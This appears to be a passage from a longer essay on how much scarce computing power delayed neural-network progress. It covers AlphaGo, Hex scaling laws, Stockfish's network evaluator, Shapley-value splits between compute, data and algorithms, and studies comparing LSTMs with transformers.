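The basic idea was older, but slow computers had limited its use. Schraudolph and colleagues cite a 1993 program by Bernd Brügmann that played respectable Go by sampling possible continuations. In backgammon, according to Tesauro, a careful rollout of one decision usually took several hours of processor time in 1995. By 1997 he and Gregory Galperin had a faster version that could choose a move in 5 to 10 seconds and cut the program's errors by a factor of four to six. The tree added something new, but researchers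 had less reason to look for it while each sample took so much computing time.

AlphaGo combined this search with convolutional networks, one to suggest moves and another to estimate the winner. The networks had about 13 layers and no residual (skip) connections. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a data problem that compute solved. When the team trained the second network on positions from human games, the network memorized the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on those positions but 0.37 on new ones. They then had the program play 30 million games against itself and used one position from each. The error on new positions fell to 0.23, almost the same as on the training positions.

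AlphaGo Zero replaced the plain convolutional network of earlier versions with a deep residual one. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that this change added about 600 Elo points, on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. The residual network was also roughly three times as deep, however, so it took more computation. Search added far more, raising the largest network from 3,055 points to 5,185. The version that beat Lee was rated at about 3,740, so even the best network of 2017 needed search to play at that level.

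### How far compute explains the delay

Andy Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much more compute is needed as a game gets larger. He trained hundreds of AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board, on boards from 3 to 9 cells wide. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised a network's strength by about 500 Elo points until it approached perfect play. Each extra cell of width multiplied the compute needed for a given level of play by about seven. Compute for training and compute during play could also substitute for each other. With ten times as much training compute, a network needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well.

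If Go followed the same rule, moving from a 9-by-9 board to the full 19-by-19 board would multiply the compute needed by 7¹⁰, or about 280 million. At Schmidhuber's rate of hardware progress, this alone would take 42 years. The number is only a rough guide, because it extrapolates to a different game and to boards far larger than those Jones tested. But it suggests why a method that played weakly on a small board in 1993 was far from playing well on the full board, and why reaching that level within 25 years took specialized chips and much larger budgets.

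By the same scale, the 600 points from residual networks were equivalent to about 16 times as much compute, a large gain but a small one beside the 30 million-fold increase between TD-Gammon and AlphaGo. David Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that his program, KataGo, reached the level of comparable systems with about a fiftieth of the compute. It did so partly by having the network predict who would own each point, as Schraudolph and colleagues had done. Even if AlphaZero had needed only a fiftieth of its compute, ASCI Red would have taken more than 20 years to train it. The evidence from Go therefore fits the moderate form of the thesis fairly well.

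Jones's networks all used the AlphaZero method, so his results can't show how far the methods of 1993 would have got with the same compute. Matthew Lai's *Giraffe* (2015) comes closer to testing this. Lai trained a chess network with three hidden layers through self-play, using KnightCap's learning rule. After three days on a machine with two ten-core processors, it played at about the level of an International Master, the title below grandmaster. Lai used ReLUs, a newer optimizer, and a carefully designed set of inputs, but no convolution or residual connections. A 1990s learning rule could therefore take a neural network much further in chess once hardware was faster, though still not to the level of the best conventional programs.

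Today's chess programs complicate the story because their networks need so little computation per position. In 2020 Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, adopted a type of network that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi two years earlier. The network had about 10 million weights and ran on an ordinary processor. Its 41,024 inputs per side described where each piece stood relative to the king, and only about 30 were on at a time. Most moves switched just a few inputs on or off, so the program updated the first layer's totals instead of recalculating them. The later layers were fully connected but tiny. Scoring a position took fewer than 20,000 multiply-add operations, not much more than TD-Gammon's 16,000.

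A researcher in 1995 could therefore have run such a network, but it would have been too slow to win. The processor that ran LeNet-5 would have scored perhaps 350 positions a second, while good chess programs with hand-made formulas examined tens of thousands. By 2020 processors could multiply dozens of small whole numbers with one instruction, and the network slowed Stockfish by only about half. The useful change was that networks had become faster relative to simple formulas. General progress in processor speed would not have done this, which supports Hooker's hardware-lottery argument.

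Training would have been difficult in 1995 but probably not impossible. Stockfish's developers used hundreds of millions of positions, each scored by the program's own search. At one second per position, scoring half a billion would have taken one computer 16 years, or a hundred computers two months. A company like IBM could have afforded that, although the slower programs of the time would have given less accurate scores. Much of the delay in chess, unlike in Go, was therefore due to a missing design, and nobody had much reason to look for it while programs with hand-made formulas kept improving as processors got faster.

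## Statistical estimates of the shares of compute, data and algorithms

Reruns and ablations compare a few networks at a time. Some researchers have instead collected published results for a hundred or more networks and estimated how much of the overall improvement came from compute, from data and from algorithms. These shares are hard to interpret, so a large share for compute may not support the compute-bottleneck thesis as strongly as it seems to.

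### Dividing a gain among causes that multiply

Suppose an old network scores 10 points on a test, and that more compute would double any network's score and a better method would triple it. A network with both would score 60, leaving a 50-point improvement to divide between the two causes.

| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to the method |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first (10, 20, 60) | 10 points (20%) | 40 points (80%) |
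| Method first (10, 30, 60) | 30 points (60%) | 20 points (40%) |
| Average of the two orders | 20 points (40%) | 30 points (60%) |

When causes multiply a score, the one counted last gets more credit than if it were counted first, because it multiplies a score that the other has already raised. Neither order is more correct. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages each cause's credit over all possible orders (six for three causes). Order has the opposite effect in Karpathy's rerun of the 1989 digit reader, where modern methods and extra data together removed 58 errors. The methods get 86% of the credit if they are counted first and 52% if they are counted last, so their Shapley share is 69%.

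When the effects of causes multiply, logarithms give each cause the same share whichever is counted first. A cause that doubles the result accounts for ln 2/ln 6, or 39%, of a sixfold gain. But neither logarithms nor averaging over the possible orders helps much when one cause has no effect without the other. If a new method works only on a fast computer, and the fast computer is no use without the method, each gets a Shapley share of one half, even though removing either would eliminate the whole gain.

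### Image recognition after AlexNet

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated Shapley shares for ImageNet, extending an earlier collection of 124 vision models. They assumed that a network's accuracy is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for "effective compute" C and one for "effective data" D. Fitting the published results gave

C = constant + 0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × ln(training compute),

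D = constant + 0.019 × (years since 2012) + 0.063 × ln(training images).

Doubling the training compute adds 0.154 × 0.693 = 0.107 to C, about as much as eight months of better algorithms. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation on resampled data, the average was nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months.

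These formulas represent algorithms only by the calendar year, so anything that improved over time, other than compute and the number of images, counts as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth that measured inputs cannot explain.

The table gives the resulting shares for some well-known networks. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with skip connections, BiT-L is a larger network of the same family, and ViT-H/14 is a transformer for images.

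| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | Same data |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | BiT-L | 31% | 47% | 22% |

Over the longest of these spans, compute and algorithms contributed equally and data much less. The algorithms' share was largest in the first years after AlexNet. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated that new algorithms helped mainly by making better use of compute and only a little by making better use of data, as the moderate form of the thesis predicts. The small share for data is less certain, because they had too few results to estimate its effect reliably and had to add assumptions about plausible values to get stable estimates.

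In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown retrained well-known networks on ImageNet and counted the arithmetic operations each needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Their method needs no such formula. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times fewer operations than AlexNet, and the best network of 2019 needed 44 times fewer, so the requirement halved every 16 months. At Schmidhuber's rate, hardware became about 25 times cheaper over the seven years from AlexNet to 2019.

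The figure of 44 depends on incidental choices. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping there would have lowered the gain to 30. The choice of target accuracy matters even more. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated a halving time of nearly eight months for networks that classify 60% of images correctly and less than one month for those that classify 88% correctly. An old network could reach a low target with enough compute, but perhaps could not reach a high one with any amount.

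The main problem with using this method to test the thesis is that it begins with AlexNet, so it leaves out whatever compute AlexNet's own methods saved compared with enlarging an earlier system. Hernandez and Brown thought such savings could be a hundredfold or more when a system does something for the first time, and warned that their factor of 44 may therefore be a serious underestimate.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's improvement over earlier entries in the ImageNet contest equalled about three years of progress at the previous rate when measured by error rate, four when measured by the logarithm of the error rate, and six when measured by its reciprocal. AI Impacts prefers the last two measures because cutting errors from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting them from 2% to 1%.

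By any of these measures, AlexNet was several years ahead of the trend but not more than ten. The trend consists of only two earlier contests, both won by support vector machines. The jump shows how far neural networks had overtaken a rival method by 2012, but it doesn't show whether neural networks themselves had suddenly improved.

### Language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied similar statistics to 231 language models published from 2012 to 2023. Their formula for the prediction error has one term that shrinks as the number of weights N grows and another that shrinks as the amount of training text D grows:

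error = A/N^α + B/D^β.

In the model, better algorithms multiply the effective values of N and D by a factor that grows exponentially with time. On this model, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with an interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from algorithms between 2014 and 2023. Training compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so it accounts for slightly under two-thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

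Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley shares. In the table, "better algorithms" combines their figures for more efficient use of weights and of text.

| From | To | Larger networks | More text | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 13% | 47% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 57% | 36% | 7% |

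Ho and colleagues conclude that 60% to 95% of the gains came from "compute scaling", but this includes the gains from additional training text. Counting data separately would give compute a much lower share, especially in the earliest comparison, where larger networks contributed only 13%. They have a reasonable case for combining the two when the data is text, because plenty of it was available and using more mainly required more computation. Combining them would be much harder to defend for labelled photographs.

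Researchers also don't choose the amount of compute or data at random. A laboratory that has found a good method may spend more on it, or may find that it can outperform its competitors without spending more. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how either habit distorts the estimates. If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the formula counts some of the algorithms' benefit as a benefit of data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use less data, it overestimates that progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true gain of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

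Whitfill suspected that Ho and colleagues had overestimated algorithmic progress. They had estimated the exponent β at about 0.04, but it is around 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed. Since they calculate the rate of algorithmic progress by dividing by this exponent, their figure for data efficiency could be nine times too high. Whitfill called this a first-pass estimate, because the two sets of results differ in many other ways. If the same correction applied to their overall rate, the halving time would be over six years instead of eight months, and algorithms would account for very little of the progress. Whitfill suggested running experiments in which the researcher controls both the compute and the algorithm.

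### LSTMs against transformers

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of this kind to find out which inventions made up the 22,000-fold gain. Their ablations of separate components, described earlier, accounted for less than a tenfold gain in small networks. From other studies, they estimated that the inventions they had not tested would add less than another tenfold, which left most of the gain unexplained.

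They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, the largest with tens of millions of weights, on text from the web. For each design, they recorded the lowest prediction error that a given amount of compute C could buy. They subtracted 1.9, the part of the error that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. The results fit two simple curves:

LSTM: error − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

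Transformer: error − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

A tenfold increase in compute divides the transformer's removable error by 10^0.093, or 1.24. To get the same improvement, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times as much compute. The compute-equivalent gain of the transformer over the LSTM therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. In the experiments, this gain was about 6 at an error of 5.3 and 26 at an error of 4.4.

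This improvement is scale-dependent, unlike most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested. A transformer with roughly its 2017 components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one more scale-dependent change, in how to divide compute between a larger network and more text. An influential rule from 2020 put most additional compute into the network. In 2022 researchers replaced it with a rule that enlarges the network and the amount of text about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the new rule reduces the compute needed by less than a factor of ten at most of the scales in use, but that the saving grows in very large networks. Ellis and Morgan had studied the same balance for speech networks in 1999.

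The latest version of the study, from November 2026, extends the curves to the largest training runs of 2023 and estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The abstract of the version presented at the ICML conference in 2026 gives 6,930-fold, the same as an earlier estimate by Gundlach and colleagues. In both versions, scale-dependent changes account for nearly nine-tenths of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues is between six and seven times the lower total.

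These totals are very uncertain. If the difference between the two exponents is made 25% smaller or larger, with the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the result ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Epoch AI objected in a 2026 newsletter that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. Gundlach and colleagues concede that few people have studied how best to enlarge an LSTM, so one with better settings might keep up for longer. Their finding that the gap widened within the range they tested is much more certain than any estimate of how wide it eventually became.

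Scale-dependence could explain why estimates of the transformer's value differ so much. Ho and colleagues put its compute-equivalent gain at about 7, while Hernandez and Brown found 61 in a comparison with an older translation system. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues estimated 20 to 50 from translation results in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). These comparisons used different baselines and amounts of compute, so we should not expect a single number.

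Sanderson and colleagues also tested several later changes on two sizes of a small transformer. They had predicted that changes to attention, the mechanism that connects words with one another, would help only at large scale. Two such changes are sparse attention, which connects each word with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention, which shares part of the calculation. A compute-equivalent gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

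| Change | Gain with 50 million weights | Gain with 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | 1.87 | 1.35 |

As predicted, the two changes to attention harmed performance in the smaller network and did almost no harm in the larger one. Neither became an advantage, so the experiment shows only that the harm shrank. Sanderson and colleagues classed the other two changes as independent of compute, although their benefit also changed with size, in the opposite direction. The results are suggestive at best, because the experiment covered only two sizes and training stopped well before the networks had finished learning. They do show how a researcher with a small computer could have rejected sparse attention too early.

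### Why a fixed split can mislead

In the usual estimates, researchers assume that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. They then calculate A by dividing capability by T. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* contrasts this with an extreme alternative in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, so improving the algorithms stops raising capability once A reaches T.

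If A = 100 and T = 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. If compute (T) rises to 100 and the algorithms (A) stay the same, capability becomes 100 × 100 = 10,000. Dividing capability by T gives an algorithm quality of 10 before and 100 after, so the statistics would show tenfold algorithmic progress even though the algorithms had not changed. Conversely, improving A from 10 to 100 while T was still 10 would produce no measurable benefit.

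Real algorithms probably fall between these two formulas. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research organization Forethought, calculates how much the difference matters. The earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study estimated a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, about twice AlexNet's compute, the gain would have been only 155-fold, nearly all of it from replacing LSTMs with transformers. Algorithms would then have doubled the value of a given amount of compute about every 13 months instead of every seven.

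The choice of baseline causes a similar problem. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of ever larger transformers, each made twice as efficient by the same improvement. Compared with LSTMs, the series appears to gain about 63% in algorithmic efficiency every year, because each model uses more compute than the last. Compared with ordinary transformers, it gains nothing after the initial doubling. Both figures are correct, because the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the older method used for comparison and the amount of compute.

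It is hard to determine from existing records of published models how common scale-dependence is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress from benchmark scores, but it has too few suitable models across different amounts of compute to test for scale-dependence. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may also have come from cleaner or artificially generated training data, according to the Epoch AI newsletter, whose author also worked on the 2024 study of language models. If so, the statistical estimates count some gains from data as gains from algorithms. The newsletter's author guessed that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, but gave an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

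### Applying the estimates to the 1990s

If good algorithms show their advantage only at scale, a shortage of compute makes them both less useful and harder to recognize. As a rough illustration, the fitted curves for LSTMs and transformers cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM would do better. LeNet-5 used 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP in 1998, and the original LSTM used 3.2 × 10¹³ in 1997. A researcher who had invented the transformer then and tested it with similar compute would probably have seen little reason to pursue it.

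This calculation extends the curves a thousandfold below the range that Gundlach and colleagues used to fit them, so the crossing point could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. It also suggests that researchers soon had enough compute to benefit from the transformer. The Montreal language model of 2000 used 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, at which the same curves give the transformer a 13-fold advantage. Scarce compute could have hidden that advantage from most researchers in the 1990s, but it is a weaker explanation for why nobody introduced the transformer until 2017.

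Forethought argues that more compute also makes such discoveries easier, because a large advantage is visible even in a clumsy first attempt. With today's training runs, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM. With little compute, the difference is small, and a researcher has to tune both designs carefully to notice it. This supports Moravec's view that faster machines lead people to better ideas. Small tests can also make a change look better than it is. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher who said that many changes that look good in small networks fail in large ones.

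The widening gap counts against the strong form of the thesis, and also against the moderate form, since no fixed multiple of compute would let an LSTM keep up with a transformer. The many smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested fit the moderate form much better. Nobody has measured in the same way whether the gains from ReLUs, scaled starting weights or batch normalization grow with compute, though these techniques matter more for the period before 2012.

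Nearly all the data in these studies come from 2012 or later, so applying their rates to earlier decades is extrapolation. Training compute grew 170,000-fold from LeNet-5 in 1998 to AlexNet in 2012. If better algorithms had also halved the compute requirement every 16 months over those 14 years, as Hernandez and Brown found for later networks, the algorithms would have contributed a further 1,450-fold gain, or 38% of the total on a logarithmic scale. With Erdil and Besiroglu's estimated halving time of nine months, the algorithms' share would be 52%. The ends of their interval, 25 and 4 months, give 28% and 71%.

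Even the slower of the two central rates looks too fast for that period. The largest saving AlexNet's builders measured for a single method was the sixfold speedup from ReLUs, which leaves most of a 1,450-fold gain unexplained. Progress may have been slower while few people worked on neural networks, or the methods may have saved much more at AlexNet's scale than in the small tests.

Hernandez and Brown first wanted to ask what an elite team from 2012 could have achieved with much more compute, which is almost exactly the question the thesis raises. They dropped it because nobody can observe the answer. The closest substitute they could think of was to recruit talented physicists and mathematicians who did not know modern machine learning and have them work on the same problems without access to modern results, but they thought this would be very expensive.
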